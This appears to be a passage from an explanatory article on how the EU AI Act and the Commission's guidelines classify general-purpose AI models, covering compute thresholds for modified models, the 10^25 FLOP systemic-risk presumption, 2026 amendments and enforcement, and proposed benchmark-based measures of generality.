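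The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and intends to follow its own interpretation, so developers have good reason to follow it too. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the test's threshold, and another 126 that might have.

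### Modified models

Under the Commission's approach, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Retraining a model usually leaves the number of parameters about the same, so the rule effectively depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For GPT-3, with 300 billion training tokens, the limit would be about 100 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit. The smaller version of BERT took 384 machine-hours to pretrain and at most one to fine-tune, or at most about 0.3% of the pretraining time.

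A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the limit. This is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if the original model falls in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, and about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ otherwise. This limit can be far stricter than one based on the actual figure. If an ordinary general-purpose model took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, while a company that can't know or estimate the figure can use only a sixtieth as much.

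The guidelines also have no rule for adding up modifications by separate companies. If three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would together nearly double the total compute, but perhaps none would become a provider.

The indicator works only if a large change in a model takes a large amount of computation. This is doubtful, given that Davidson and colleagues found large gains from techniques that need little computation, such as better prompts. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the new training data, so it probably does little harm that the rule covers few of these modifiers. The narrow coverage matters more for the most powerful models, because a modifier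 who becomes the provider of one must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act itself sets a separate threshold for the most powerful models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can happen before training begins.

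The higher threshold covers more kinds of computation, including the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. California's law does not address these points.

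A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but the provider bears the burden of proof and can't use existing safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, had already questioned whether the Act was future-proof. The threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP can now be criticised as either too low or too high. It may be too low because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Commission expects this standard to rise over time, but the threshold does not rise with it. A developer who trains on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for the 600-million-parameter reference model, crosses the threshold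 with any ordinary language model of more than about 46 billion parameters, which may be far from the frontier.

The other objection is that the threshold may become too high as algorithms improve. Kaplan's figures for Claude show this happening with California's threshold, but they don't show that any leading model has fallen below the European one.

Raising the threshold would answer the first objection but strengthen the second. The Act also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, and benchmarks look more promising because they measure capabilities directly. Until the Commission makes such changes, rebuttal and designation can correct individual errors, though each takes time from an office with few staff.

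### The law in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus changes the Act's definition of "safety component" and adds definitions for two categories of smaller company, but it does not change Article 3(63) or the articles that set out the $10^{25}$ presumption and the duties of model providers.

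Whether a model counts as general-purpose can now affect who supervises an AI system based on it. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising the system too, with some exceptions such as law enforcement.

The Commission's guidelines also appear to be unchanged. The official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), dates them July 18, 2025. A July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as July 18, 2026, but the year is probably a misprint.

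Providers have had duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the AI Office could enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order their recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

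Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company that keeps its model in-house may still have these duties. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the European Union. A bank that trained its own language model and used it only to decide on loans could therefore be a provider.

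### Measuring generality directly

In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office judged benchmarks "still too immature" to classify models reliably. But in the final guidelines, the Commission wrote that it might take benchmarks into account in future. Later that year, the European Commission (2025) announced that its research service, the Joint Research Centre, had released six outside studies on how to classify and assess these models.

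Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, took on the definition itself for the Joint Research Centre. An academic paper with nearly the same title, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring a model in four areas of cognition:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
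- quantitative and logical reasoning

The scores come from a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, in which evaluators first rate how much of each ability a question requires. A model's score in an area then reflects how difficult the questions can become before the model starts to fail, rather than just how many it answers correctly. This makes results from different tests easier to compare, because a high score on easy questions is no longer mistaken for great ability.

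The framework then combines the four scores into one measure of generality, and the result depends on how they are combined. If one model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another scores 4 in every area, their averages are equal, but the second model is more general in the ordinary sense. Taking the lowest score instead would give 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. With either method, somebody still has to decide what score counts as "significant".

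Cognitive areas are a better basis than a list of tasks in one respect, because nobody can raise a model's score by splitting translation into twenty language pairs. But the choice of areas favours models that handle language. An image generator might do badly on reasoning and comprehension, yet the Commission accepts that one can be a general-purpose model because it produces a wide range of pictures. Regulators would therefore have to change either the measure or their view of image models.

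Another study, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, concerns the higher threshold. It combines scores on benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a measure of high-impact capabilities, using principal component analysis to weight the scores. The enforcement authority sets the cut-off by choosing a reference model.

This removes some discretion over the weights, but the statistics reflect how models differ, not which abilities matter to society. A benchmark on which every model scores 95% may receive very little weight, however dangerous the ability it tests. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum, and the best models already scored over 90% on HumanEval, the study's programming test, in 2024. The study recommends updating the method every six months and having experts from several disciplines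 oversee the choice of tests.

As in California, direct tests could not completely replace the compute threshold, because they require a finished model. They would be most useful where the Commission's current test is weakest, such as for models that only write software or small models that learned their abilities from much larger ones.
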